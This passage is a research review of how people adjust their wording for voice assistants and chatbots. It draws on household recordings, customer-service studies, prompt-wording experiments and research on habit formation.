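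*This Is Not What We Wanted* (Reeves, Porcheron and Fischer, 2019) compares the two failures. The question about "b b intro" was wrong, but Emma could answer "no" and move on. The replies about the quiz gave the family no idea which word to change, so they tried tiny changes. How people reword a request therefore depends partly on the error message, and a vague message can keep a family repeating the word that caused the problem.

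### Pauses, silence and permission

The Kents usually left about a second between "Alexa" and the rest of a request. A person called by name might answer "yes?" in that gap, but at the Kents' table other family members used it to talk. During one of Susan's attempts, Carl asked about the game's name, and during another he told Liam to eat his "brown stuff" as well. The person making the request then carried on as if nobody had interrupted. Porcheron and colleagues think people could fit these remarks in so neatly because requests to the Echo always have the same form, which makes the gap easy to predict.

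The family also went quiet for the machine. As Susan began one request, the laughter subsided, and nobody spoke while they waited for a reply. Silence makes the answer easier to hear and keeps other voices out of the recording that the software transcribes. The researchers don't claim that the Kents knew about the second benefit, and they didn't measure whether silence improved recognition. However, background speech and television caused most of the failures in the smartwatch logs described earlier.

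*Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment* (Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal, 2023) describes a similar moment at a birthday dinner in Germany. A young man, Jan-Ole, asked Alexa to tell his girlfriend's father a joke. His girlfriend and her mother were laughing loudly in the kitchen next door, and he called out to them that Alexa was telling a joke. Here the device had already recognized the request, so his call for quiet was for the two men listening.

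Families also have to settle who may speak to the Echo, because anyone in the room can give it a command and nobody can keep hold of it like a television remote. The Kent children had a running joke of getting it to play music their parents disliked. When Liam objected to Beat the Intro, Carl supported Susan's right to choose by pointing out that it was Mother's Day. Later, when Emma said "Alexa", Susan told her to hold on a minute, but Emma continued more loudly with "resume music", and the music started.

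These observations come from audio recordings of ordinary evenings, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Porcheron and colleagues use the Kents to illustrate methods they found across all five homes, but they don't say how often each one occurred. The Kents were also new to the device, and some of the confusion may have faded with practice.

### Why a request may not be a conversation

*Learning how to talk* (Reeves, Fischer and colleagues, 2019), by the same research group, uses the term "input design" for the work of shaping speech for a device. Its main example comes from another moment at the Kents' table, when the family had been struggling with a shopping list and Liam pretended to discipline Alexa for misbehaving.

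Liam first told Alexa that it was going to have a "time out", and Alexa replied that no timer was set. He then ordered it to sit in the naughty corner for ten minutes, but put the wake word at the end. On his third attempt, he said "Alexa" loudly and repeated the order, and Alexa started a ten-minute timer. He had moved the wake word to the front and produced one fluent sentence, both of which make for a good command, but Alexa carried out a different command from the one he gave.

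The researchers doubt that exchanges with the Echo are conversations, because people normally work out together what a remark means. Suppose someone at dinner asks, "Is there any salt?" If her neighbour passes the salt, they have both treated the question as a request. If he says "yes" and goes on eating, she can object and they can sort it out. With the Echo, designers decide in advance what counts as a question or an instruction, and users can't follow how the software transcribes and interprets what they say.

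The Kents' reaction to the quiz replies supports this argument. When Alexa called Susan's instruction a "question", they treated the reply as a faulty output, not as a comment on her phrasing, and tried again. The researchers therefore prefer to speak of requests and responses, which occur within a conversation that people are having with each other.

Whether people go quiet after speaking to Alexa also suggests whether they expect an answer. At a New Year's party in another of the five homes, Isabel asked for "some New Year's music", a request that would have seemed fine to a guest or host, but Alexa played instrumental jazz. "Alexa, this is not what we wanted," she said, laughing. Although she used the wake word, her remark was a joke for the people around her, and nobody went quiet to wait for an answer, as the Kents had done after Liam's polite request for a quiz.

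People also try to word some remarks so that they don't wake the device, as *Learning how to talk* discusses. Two flatmates in Germany woke their smart speaker by accident while setting it up. They were joking about one of them misusing the other's contacts, and one said "Alexa, call my Mom" as an example. Alexa answered that it couldn't find that name.

Part of this argument depends on the technology of the time. An assistant that runs on a language model can treat "no, the game" as a correction of its last answer, which makes resolving a misunderstanding more of a joint effort. But even with a better model, the family still has to settle whether Emma may interrupt her mother. If people no longer need a wake word before each request, they may also have to be more careful about remarks the device could mistake for requests.

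### Fitting the turns

In *Joint journeys*, Hector (2025) examines where people in German homes put a smart speaker, how they fit their talk to its turns, how they personalise it and how they react when it goes wrong. Hector also worked with Habscheid and Hrncal on recordings from eight households, including videos of people setting up their devices and about 31 hours of audio. In most of the homes, the researchers recorded once after installation and again three to four months later.

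In nearly all the successful exchanges that Habscheid and colleagues recorded, the user said the wake word, waited until the device was ready, made a short request and got a response. Beate, a retired official in her sixties, asked Google's assistant about the weather this way. When it answered, she said "hm hm", as she might have to a person, but such remarks often have no effect on the software. To ask a follow-up question, users usually had to repeat the wake word. They also had to name the subject again, because the assistants were poor at interpreting words like "it" that referred back to the previous turn.

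The 2023 article by the same three researchers describes how one of the flatmates, Lukas, ran into these limits when he tried to shorten a kitchen timer. About 40 seconds after setting it for 20 minutes, he asked for "timer minus five minutes", and Alexa started a second timer for five minutes. He told it to delete timers one and two, which it could not process, and he needed three more commands to delete them and set a new one. A person would have understood that he wanted the food out five minutes sooner, but Lukas had to break his request into separate steps that the software could perform.

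New owners of a smart speaker may find its failures amusing, and some push it until it says something absurd. Habscheid and colleagues found that the fun can wear off, after which people who want to use the device are more likely to adapt to it. Some give up instead. In a recording from a later stage of use, a man called Robin asked Google's assistant about a bus, specifying the stop, the destination and the time. The assistant kept choosing the wrong stop and reading out long answers, which he could cancel but not correct. His requests became vaguer until he simply asked when the bus was coming, and he told the assistant that it was useless.

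Robin's last request was short, but it left out everything the assistant needed, so he had not simplified it to suit the machine. The researchers attribute the omissions to his dwindling willingness to make an effort. Word counts from a log would not show whether a speaker was resigned, like Robin, or deliberately brief, like Luger and Sellen's users.

For *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) gave Alexa to nine families with children, none of whom had used it before, and visited them three times over five weeks to track how they responded to failed requests. Over that time, both children and adults became significantly less likely to repeat a failed request. They seem to have learned that the same words would probably fail again. But no other way of repairing a failure became significantly more common, so the families didn't clearly replace repetition with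 rewording.

The study also found no significant effect of age on how people tried to repair a failure, although children in several of the experiments described earlier spoke louder where adults rephrased. Mavrina and colleagues studied only nine families, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Children at home may also copy their parents, as Emma and Liam did when they repeated Susan's request for a quiz.

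### How far does the device adapt?

Hector argues that accommodation between users and smart speakers is mutual, because people adapt their language to the device and the device becomes personalised to them. In linguistics, accommodation usually means shifting towards or away from how the other person talks.

The German recordings contain some evidence that the device also adapts to the household. While Lukas and his flatmate Alex were setting up their Echo, Alex asked it to put bananas on the shopping list, and Lukas was impressed that it could tell their voices apart. Once a household links its contacts, accounts and lamps to a smart speaker, the device can also carry out requests that would have failed before.

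Users do much of the work of personalising a smart speaker themselves, using options that a company has designed. Jan-Ole asked Alexa to call his girlfriend, Damaris, but it couldn't find her in his contacts. He checked the app on his phone and found her name there, but couldn't work out why the call failed. The couple eventually gave up. Personalising the device gave them another task, and they had to share information about themselves before it could work at all.

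People and the speaker also change at different speeds and for different reasons. Lukas changed his timer request within seconds of a failure. The Echo changes when somebody edits a setting or Amazon updates the software. Amazon can use recordings from many homes to improve recognition for customers in general, but the improvement may not match how a particular family talks. An update could also break a phrase that a family relies on.

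The 2023 article explains that Lucy Suchman, whose study of photocopier users appeared earlier, accepts that people and machines shape each other but calls the relationship one of "dissymmetry" because they do so in different ways. Hector's claim holds in this weaker sense. The people in these homes and the systems they used both changed, but only the people adjusted their talk from one turn to the next to repair a misunderstanding.

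To show that a smart speaker had learned one household's way of speaking, researchers could look for a request that failed in the first weeks but succeeded months later in the same words, with no settings changed. They would then have to try the same request on a new smart speaker in the same room. If the new one also understood it, the company had probably improved the software for everyone.

### Places and phrases

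Where people put a smart speaker affects what they have to do to be heard. One woman in *Towards Accounting for Nonhuman Agency in Technology Design for Aging* kept hers on a shelf just outside the kitchen, where friends at the dining table could ask it questions. She wanted it mainly for cooking timers, but the wall sometimes blocked her voice, so she had learned to step out of the kitchen before speaking. A 73-year-old woman in *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers* instead moved her speaker to suit a routine she already had. She described moving it and her medicine box to the same corner of the kitchen because she needed water to take her pills.

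Both women described these arrangements to interviewers, as did the 12 smart speaker users interviewed in the summer of 2018 for Brause and Blank's *Externalized Domestication*. One of them, Adam, said his household had used the command "good night house" every night for about a year. It switched off lights, amplifiers and anything streaming from the internet, and turned on the bedroom lights upstairs. The phrase resembles something one might say to a person, but it triggers a list of actions that somebody had set up beforehand.

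Others had spread their devices around the home. Peter had an Echo in every room and used them to tell his wife he was going out without having to find her first. They also added items to a shared shopping list while one of them was on the way to the shop. Lucas put a small smart speaker in the bathroom to dictate reminders when he had an idea in the shower. Daniel asked Alexa to turn on the light as he came through the door, because the nearest switch was on the far side of the room.

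Peter had also written his own program for keeping track of medicine. He told Alexa when he took a pill and asked the next day what time that had been. He had to remember to report each pill aloud, which is a considerable adjustment, but he had designed the routine and the commands himself. Most users can't write such a program. Seven of the 12 interviewees described themselves as technically proficient, and Brause and Blank recruited mainly through online groups for smart speaker owners, so their setups were probably more elaborate than most.

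Brause and Blank argue that domestication theory should pay more attention to connected devices. Adam's smart speaker changed how his family used the lights and the amplifier, and Andrew, who liked to hear podcasts as he walked from room to room, bought more speakers than he had planned. Brause and Blank call this influence of networked devices on each other "externalization". It helps explain why a change of wording can lead to a change of routine. For example, once one phrase controls everything downstairs, a family has a reason to go to bed in the same order each night. Brause and Blank did not check whether any family did this.

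Interviews may also leave out adjustments that people no longer notice or that someone else made for them. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of Smart Speakers in Behavioral Intervention Research*, older adults rated their devices as easy to use throughout the study. But the researchers' field notes list five cases where they suggested rewording a command and five where they suggested moving the device for a better Wi-Fi signal. Participants may have sincerely found the smart speaker easy to use because they had help when problems arose.

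Examples of households renaming lamps and rooms are harder to find than examples of fixed commands. Brause and Blank describe no family that renamed a lamp because the software kept confusing it with another, or that started using the name in the app, though either would make sense. The recorded scenes from the Kents' home and the German households mostly involve games, timers, information and phone calls. The best example is still the Consumer Reports reviewer's "kitchen sink light", which shows a user adopting a name but not a household changing how its members talk about the lamp.

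There is more evidence that one person sometimes asks on behalf of others. In the Kents' recordings, Emma asked her mother, Susan, to request "a normal quiz". Susan's request failed, and soon all four were giving commands, so no one spoke for the others for long. Jan-Ole's role was clearer. When Damaris told him what to do about the missing contact, he replied that he had already done it, and he kept control of the settings. This happened during the first installation, so it doesn't show whether he also became the one who usually spoke to the device.

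A month of recordings may be too short for such roles to settle. In *This is not what we wanted*, an article for psychologists about the same five homes, Reeves and Porcheron left open whether people would abandon these clumsy assistants or develop new ways of talking to them, as they had adapted to the mouse and keyboard. Adam said "good night house" for a year, which suggests that a phrase can last once it does something useful every evening, but nobody recorded how he and his family had worded their requests before they set up the phrase.

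## Do people still adjust to chatbots that understand ordinary language?

A chatbot can respond sensibly to almost any wording, so nobody has to set up a phrase like Adam's "good night house" first. If people reword their requests only so that a machine will recognise them, they will presumably write to a chatbot much as they would to a person.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people have only partly stopped adjusting their phrasing for chatbots. They are still blunter with chatbots than with other people, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with making themselves understood. They have also had to learn how much to tell a system that will accept almost any request.

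### Blunter, but no less clear

In *Mind the Gap*, Amazon researchers Zhang and Yu (2025) compared messages customers had sent to human service agents with messages customers had sent to chatbots. They looked at the stage where customers explain what they need, and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Quality | Score of messages to human agents, relative to messages to chatbots |
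|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% |
| Grammar | +5.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% |
| Informativeness | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Clarity | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% (not significant) |

Customers were less polite and took less care over grammar with chatbots than with human agents, but their messages were about as clear and informative. The differences are fairly small. If messages to chatbots averaged 3.0 for politeness, for example, messages to human agents would have averaged about 3.4. Zhang and Yu also describe the chatbot messages as shorter, although none of their six scores measures length.

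The model scored each message separately, without a label identifying the recipient, which should have limited bias. But Zhang and Yu report no check against human judges, and they combined politeness and formality in one score, so a friendly but casual message could lose points. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't rescore them, and the paper gives only relative differences.

A bigger problem is that the study compares existing conversations rather than randomly assigning customers to a chatbot or a person. Customers who reached a human agent may have had different problems or been different sorts of people, so some of the gap in politeness could have existed regardless of who answered.

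### Training the software on blunt messages

Zhang and Yu also tested whether a difference in style makes customers harder to understand. They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to pick each customer's purpose from a fixed list. They trained it on 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

The researchers then had Claude rewrite the training messages in two styles, terse and formal. In their example, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the terse version. The formal version opened with "Good afternoon!" and ended with thanks.

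Training on the original messages together with both sets of rewrites raised accuracy by 2.9% relative to training on the originals alone. Training on only the terse rewrites lowered it by 2.6%, and training on only the formal ones lowered it by 1.8%. Zhang and Yu conclude that variety helps more than any single style. However, the combined set contained three versions of each message, so some of the gain may have come from having more examples.

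Training on terse messages didn't help the model with terse customers, possibly because the rewritten messages were too terse. Real messages to chatbots scored about 5% lower on grammar and about 1% lower on vocabulary than messages to human agents. The terse rewrites scored 16% lower on grammar and 13% lower on vocabulary than the originals, so the model learned from messages much rougher than the ones in the test.

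Finally, the researchers left the training data unchanged and had Claude rewrite the blunter customer messages to resemble messages to human agents before the software processed them. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. They suspect the rewriting lost small clues to what the customer wanted. Customers who polished their own messages would presumably keep those clues, so the result doesn't show that politeness lowers accuracy. But it gives companies a reason to train their software on the way people write to chatbots rather than rewrite their messages.

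### Who might be reading?

People may leave out "please" because they believe extra words confuse the software, or because they feel there is nobody to be polite to. Only the first reason makes the omission an adjustment in the sense used here, and it's impossible to tell from the message alone which reason applies.

Zhang and Yu's scores fit the second motive slightly better. People who expect Alexa to mishear them tend to speak more carefully, whereas these customers wrote less carefully. But a customer who thinks chatbots pick out keywords might also see no point in good grammar.

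An experiment that predates current chatbots comes closer to separating the two motives. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, worked with a telecommunications company whose website had a chat service called Lisa. Lisa introduced itself as an automated chatbot, but employees answered when the software couldn't. In February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to different versions of the chat. In one version, customers learned at the start that a human colleague would read their message if Lisa couldn't answer it.

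Customers who received the notice wrote an average of 8.75 words per message, 23% more than the 7.12 written by those who did not. The share of function words, such as "the" and "and", was also higher, at 40% compared with 35%. Everyone used the same software, so its actual ability to understand them cannot explain the difference.

Customers might still have written more because they expected a person to understand more. To test this, Gnewuch and colleagues ran a second experiment online and traced the change to people's concern about making a good impression. In a further test with 410 participants, they removed the hint that the chatbot might not know the answer, and the notice had the same effect.

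The software also seems to have handled the fuller messages less well. Lisa replied automatically only when the software was more than 95% confident of what the customer wanted. Employees sent an average of 0.74 replies per chat without the notice and 1.03 with it. Part of the increase may have come from customers asking for a person, which the notice made more common, although few did so in any version. Short messages can therefore be easier for a machine to handle, even when the writer is only being casual.

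Researchers could test whether people write longer messages to a current chatbot out of social obligation or because they think it can handle them. They could tell half the users that an employee might read the conversation. Within each half, they could tell some users that the chatbot handles long messages well and others that it works best with keywords. If messages were longer mainly among users told about the employee, social obligation would be the better explanation. If they were longer mainly among users told that the chatbot handles long messages well, the better explanation would be that people adapt to what they think it can recognize.

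Other findings are compatible with both motives. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, cite research in which people became less polite over the course of an interaction, and did so faster with an AI system than with other people. They may have stopped feeling obliged to be polite, or noticed that politeness made no difference. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared real users of an assistant with language models playing the part of users. Only the simulated users were polite in every conversation, so a company that tests its chatbot only on simulated customers may be unprepared for how real ones write.

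### Do people pick up a chatbot's style?

People could also adjust by matching the chatbot's writing style. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people in the United States use NAVI, a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, to find an embassy on a map. About half used a warm, encouraging version of NAVI, and the others used a curt one.

The friendly version wrote longer replies and used more positive words, but the length of people's messages did not differ significantly between versions, and there was no clear sign that people moved towards NAVI's style or its positive vocabulary. In 15 of 37 word categories, NAVI's usage was reliably linked to the user's. The link was fairly strong for numbers, with a correlation of 0.39. But someone who has just read that the church is four blocks away has good reason to mention four blocks, so the task itself could account for much of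 this.

The task lasted at most eight minutes. Nobody did it with a human guide, so the experiment can't show whether people would have matched a person's style more closely.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, does compare chatbots with people. The study uses WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and measures how much more often people use a word when the other side has just used it:

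convergence = P(user uses the word, given that the chatbot just did) − P(user uses the word)

Suppose "recipe" appears in 10% of a user's messages overall, but in 24% of those that follow a chatbot message containing it. The convergence score is the difference, 0.14, which is about the average Blevins found for users' nouns.

| Who converges on whom (English) | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
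| ChatGPT on its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users on ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People on each other, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People on each other, technical support | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

By this measure, people echo ChatGPT about as much as they echo each other, while ChatGPT echoes its users two to three times as much. ChatGPT therefore does more of the adjusting, at least in its choice of words, whereas in the recordings from German homes only the people adjusted their talk from one turn to the next. However, repeating someone's noun is much easier than working out what they meant, and any two parties discussing a recipe will use some of the same words. The conversations also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

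These results are compatible with Zhang and Yu's, since a customer can be curt throughout and still pick up the word "refund" from the chatbot. It is less clear whether convergence changes during a conversation. Blevins found no consistent trend, but Mitiaeva and Xiao, who also used WildChat, report a steady decline. Their measure combines shared vocabulary, function words, politeness markers and sentiment, and they kept only conversations of at least seven turns, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

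People who talk to each other often develop a private shorthand. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) tested this with a description game, in which people played with each other or with GPT-5. Pairs of people formed shared conventions, and so did pairs of models, but pairs made up of a person and a model did not. When the researchers told GPT-5 to keep its descriptions short and use analogies, the messages became about as short as those between people, and 59% of its partners believed it was human. Participants still rated human partners more highly. If the same is true outside the game, people may have to keep giving chatbots full descriptions of things that a friend would come to understand from a single word.

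### Prompting as a skill

NAVI's users also had to think of asking for certain details, such as the fact that the right church was the tallest one, because NAVI was instructed to withhold them until somebody asked. Almost any wording of the question would have worked. People who found the embassy sent about two more messages than those who did not.

Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied with NAVI but slightly less likely to find the embassy. Derner and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on the chatbot too much and checked the map too little. A comparison group that received plain written directions did best, but those directions included the details that NAVI held back.

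A message to a language model is often called a prompt, and writing a good one partly means supplying what the model cannot know. Thousands of meals would be reasonable answers to "suggest a dinner", but context, such as four guests, one vegetarian and a broken oven, rules out most of them. An example of a recipe people enjoyed conveys a difficulty and style that are hard to describe. A constraint, such as half an hour's cooking or an answer formatted as a shopping list, excludes otherwise acceptable replies. Adding more does not always help, however. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) explains that a prompt also influences what task the model infers, and that irrelevant context can distract it.

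A caterer would also need most of this information, but would ask how many guests were coming if the customer didn't say. A chatbot may suggest a dinner for two instead, so the user has to anticipate the question. With earlier systems, people mostly learned to fix a request after it had failed. Writing a full prompt is more like what Gillespie's publishers do when they prepare a page in advance for a search engine.

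Early users also had to learn the quirks of particular models. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-3's performance varied drastically with the phrasing of a prompt and even the order of its examples. Later models may not need carefully crafted examples, but their output can still change with the phrasing of a request, how it is spread over several turns, and the answer format requested.

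Some of the old tricks for phrasing requests now make very little difference. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three kinds of instruction. Ku only asked for the answer in the first, told the model it was an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method in the second, and demanded a single letter in the third. GPT-5 got 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% right respectively, and Claude Opus 4 got 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

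The scores were already so close to 100% that better instructions could barely raise them. An exam question also contains everything needed to answer it, unlike a request for dinner. Still, telling a strong model that it is a world-class expert before each question is probably wasted effort, at least for questions like these.

### How far does wording still matter?

Ku varied the instructions around each question but left the question alone. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves while trying to keep the meaning and the correct answer the same. One arithmetic problem was to find the total thickness of four books. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, answered correctly when the problem began "Would you be so kind as to calculate" and when it was set in an artist's studio. When the rewording broke the problem into a series of smaller questions,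 Phi-4 responded that there wasn't enough information.

The model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of 500 school arithmetic problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in the original and every reworded version.

That drop looks alarming, but it greatly overstates the risk to somebody who asks a question once. The researchers tested about 20 rewordings per problem on average across their three sets of questions. If a model answered each wording correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time:

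0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Language models also wrote the rewordings, checked them and marked the answers, so a few faulty rewordings could have lowered the score further. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for those jobs, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from about 46% to about 35%.

They also conclude that sensitivity to wording doesn't fade as models improve, because the stronger models lost more from rewording than they gained. This is partly unavoidable because a model that is already right 93% of the time has little to gain. All eight of their models were also small by current standards. Their results and Ku's are compatible if large models that reason before they answer have become much less sensitive to wording, but neither study tests that directly. *ReasonIF* (2025) offers a little support for this explanation, because three reasoning models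 followed formatting instructions about equally well under two different wordings, though this was a single comparison.

Wording can matter more when a question has no single right answer. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers gave models identical genetic data and asked for the 20 most important genes among a set of borderline cases. Given two prompts with nearly the same meaning, some models produced almost the same list for both, while others produced very different lists. Repeating either prompt word for word could still give very stable results, so a user checking an answer would have learned more by rewording the question than by repeating it.

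The style of a request can also affect the length of the answer. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) compared several styles of asking for help with a recipe. Highly efficient requests got the shortest replies, while requests that sought engagement got the longest. This resembles the echoing that Blevins measured in ChatGPT. A short reply may suit someone in the middle of cooking, but a beginner who types in fragments might miss an explanation that a chattier request would have produced.

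Asking "could you please tell me" instead of "tell me", then, probably makes little difference to whether a strong chatbot answers correctly. Leaving out information matters more, as Hu and colleagues' tests of compressed questions suggested. The customers in Zhang and Yu's study skipped the courtesies but kept the details, so they left out the part that matters least to the answer.

### The rebuilt voice assistants

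Voice assistants have been slower to change than chatbots. In the introduction to their book, Habscheid and colleagues recount press reports that Amazon demonstrated a more conversational Alexa in 2023 but had not convincingly built it into the working product by 2024. The same reports described Apple, the maker of Siri, as far behind in launching chatbots. Progress was reportedly difficult in part because the companies had to keep parts of the old design so that existing features would still work. This also lets households keep using the phrases they know.

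Amazon and Google have since released Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, but the companies' claims about natural speech are weak evidence of how customers talk to these assistants. Until somebody records people using them at home, as Porcheron and colleagues did with the Kents and their Echo, researchers can only guess from the studies of chatbots.

Routine requests will probably stay short. An article that Habscheid and colleagues quote described most conversations with the old Alexa as trivial, such as commands to play music or questions about the weather. Even with a better assistant, "weather" is quicker to say than a full sentence. Requests that the old assistants couldn't handle, such as finding a song from the plot of a film, have no short form and will probably be longer, much as queries in Google's AI Mode are longer than traditional searches.

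Politeness could change differently at home than in customer service, because other people are often listening when someone speaks to a device in the kitchen. Parents may keep saying "please" to Alexa, no matter how well it understands them, because their children can hear.

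## What reinforces the adjustment?

Adjustments most obviously become habits through success and failure. If asking an assistant whether to take an umbrella brings up a list of websites, but saying "weather" brings up the forecast, the user has a reason to say "weather" next time. Users also learn phrases from their devices and copy one another, and some stop asking for anything difficult. The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

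### Learning a program's own words

The best experiment on this, and one of the oldest, is reported in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand* (Zoltan-Ford, 1991). In it, 48 adults from the Baltimore area managed a company's stock records with a program that supposedly understood everyday English. Half typed their requests, and the other half spoke into a microphone connected to a box labelled "COMPUVOICE III", which contained little more than lights and lead weights. A hidden experimenter followed each request and entered it into the real program.

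The program's messages were either terse, such as "Enter, change or display product?", or conversational, such as "Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" For half the participants, it carried out any request, however they worded it. For the other half, it accepted only requests that used its own vocabulary and sentence pattern, although nobody told them this. If they worded a request differently, it replied that it didn't understand and repeated its question.

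| First attempts that matched the program's wording, out of 10 | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 11–20 | Tasks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict program, terse | 8.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Strict program, conversational | 6.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Lenient program, terse | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Lenient program, conversational | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Overall, about 90% of first attempts matched the strict program's wording and 35% matched the lenient one's. People picked up some of the phrasing without any pressure, but rejection had a much larger effect. "Please enter product" did not count as a match for "enter product", but by a looser standard, 78% of requests to the lenient program used the program's verb. Whether people spoke or typed made no difference to how closely they conformed.

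The strict program rejected an average of 10.5 requests from each participant, mostly early on, while they were learning its wording. Participants who had to use the conversational style made almost three times as many false starts as those who had to use the terse one, partly because they tended to say "I would like" when only "I want" or "I need" would work. This suggests that people also settle on clipped wording because a two-word command offers fewer chances to go wrong.

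This is strong evidence that a program can change people's wording within a single session. It is less clear how much of the effect came from failure itself, because each error message also showed acceptable words. The Kents got no hint like this when Alexa rejected "set us a family quiz", and they kept repeating the word that was probably at fault. Zoltan-Ford did not follow the participants afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the wording lasted.

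Alexa users also reword requests after a failure, according to logs studied by Ponnusamy and colleagues. When Alexa could not find "maj and dragons", some customers gave up, some tried pronouncing "Imagine Dragons" more clearly, and others might ask for pop music instead. Most such sequences ended in success or abandonment within about five steps. But the researchers pooled millions of customers' logs, and they don't report whether someone who succeeded on a third attempt started with that wording the next time.

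The evidence that people keep using a wording because it worked comes mainly from interviews. The more frequent users in Luger and Sellen's study said they had become used to the kinds of command that worked, and that one success encouraged them to look for other things the assistant could do. Their accounts are plausible but depend on memory.

### Lessons from devices and other people

Owners of a new smart speaker may start learning how to talk to it as soon as it connects to the internet. Habscheid and colleagues filmed Damaris and Jan-Ole, one of the German couples described earlier, setting up an Echo Dot. Alexa led the conversation by suggesting requests, which the researchers describe as a kind of training in how to phrase commands. When it suggested asking about the weather, Damaris did so but added a time, which she stressed while glancing at Jan-Ole with raised eyebrows. She seems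 to have been testing how flexible the device was.

Some assistants also give instructions when a conversation breaks down. In a small test reported in *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, researchers using Siri in English answered its follow-up questions with "huh?" Siri most often responded with instructions for using it or a website that had them. Devices do supply phrases, but these studies don't show how long people keep using them, and Damaris changed hers at the first opportunity.

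People can also learn from each other. When Jan-Ole showed off Alexa by asking it to tell Damaris's father a joke, he also demonstrated how to address it to someone with little or no experience of the device. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees explored Siri's features partly to have something in common with his son, who also used it. The evidence for copying is anecdotal, and neither example shows a phrase passing from one person to another.

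### Expecting failure

People may keep adjusting even when nothing has gone wrong. In the voice experiments, they went on speaking carefully to Alexa after it had recognized their words correctly. In interviews after Zoltan-Ford's sessions, a few participants, including some whose program accepted any wording, said they had used the program's words because they were "afraid that it wouldn't work otherwise". The evidence for this mechanism is fairly good, since the voice experiments measured it directly, though only over short sessions.

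Repeated failure can also lead people to ask for less. Luger and Sellen's users generally made up their minds about an assistant after it had failed two to six times at an important task. They then often used it only for simple jobs such as setting reminders. One user, Allan, stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several attempts and used it only where he expected a reliable result. Several users never let their assistants make phone calls because they feared the embarrassment of ringing the wrong person.

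The figure of two to six failures comes from what people remembered, so it is a rough guide rather than a threshold. Someone who stops asking for cinema tickets will not discover that the assistant has improved, as they might if they kept rewording the request.

### How a habit outlasts its cause

An invented example shows how an adjustment can survive after it has stopped being useful. Suppose that an assistant understands natural wording 60% of the time and clipped wording 90% of the time. Clipping takes some effort, which the user counts as a cost of 5 percentage points. She compares the two:

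Clipped: 90 − 5 = 85

Natural: 60

Suppose an assistant correctly handles 60% of a user's requests when she phrases them as full sentences and 85% when she shortens them, so she sensibly shortens them. The company then releases an update that raises the success rate for full sentences to 95%. If she never tries a full sentence again, she will still believe that only 60% of them work. Most of her shortened requests succeed, so she has little reason to doubt her method.

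Trying a full sentence now and then may not change her mind quickly. Suppose she based her estimate on ten attempts, six of which worked, and simply adds new attempts to the old ones. Even if every new attempt succeeds, she needs 17 of them before her estimate passes 85%:

(6 + 17) / (10 + 17) ≈ 0.85

If she makes six requests a day, about the average for the households Porcheron and colleagues studied, and tries a full sentence once in every 20 requests, she will take about eight weeks to change her mind. She could change it much sooner if she hears about the update and ignores her old attempts.

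In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that people form even with extensive experience. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between two options with identical chances of winning points. The researchers first presented one option more often, which led people to see a difference that did not exist. When both options won only 25% of the time, people sampled them fairly evenly and lost this bias. When both won 75% of the time, people tended to settle on one early and kept the bias throughout.

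The assistant in the example resembles the second condition, because the user's good results discourage her from looking for better ones. Liu et al. (2025) cite further studies in which people caught in a learning trap often didn't notice that the rewards had changed, much as a user might miss an update.

In two of the three experiments in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (2024), people were more likely to escape a trap when they could observe somebody else's choices. A host who speaks to Alexa in keywords might escape the same way after hearing a guest ask a long question and get a good answer. None of these experiments involved talking to a machine, so they support the general pattern but give little evidence of how common it is among users of voice assistants.

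In Luger and Sellen's interviews, users who knew about a software update said voice recognition had improved afterwards, but they were often unsure whether they had imagined it. Most interviewees couldn't tell whether their assistant learned from them.

### Failures that the log hides

Suppose that many people use the assistant in the example before its update, and that 80% of their requests are clipped. The overall success rate is then:

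(0.80 × 90%) + (0.20 × 60%) = 84%

If everybody used natural wording, the success rate would be 60%. It can rise to 84% because customers have learned to shorten their requests, without any improvement in the software. A manager who sees only the overall rate might conclude that the assistant understands people fairly well. The customers' adjustment hides the fault that caused it, and the effort it took them isn't recorded in the log.

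The way a company defines success can hide still more. The Alexa system that Ponnusamy and colleagues describe counts a sequence of requests as successful if it finds no sign of failure, such as a customer saying "stop" or abandoning a request that Alexa could not carry out. A clipped request that works leaves no sign that the customer would have preferred to say something else, and a request like Allan's for cinema tickets no longer appears in the log once the user stops making it.

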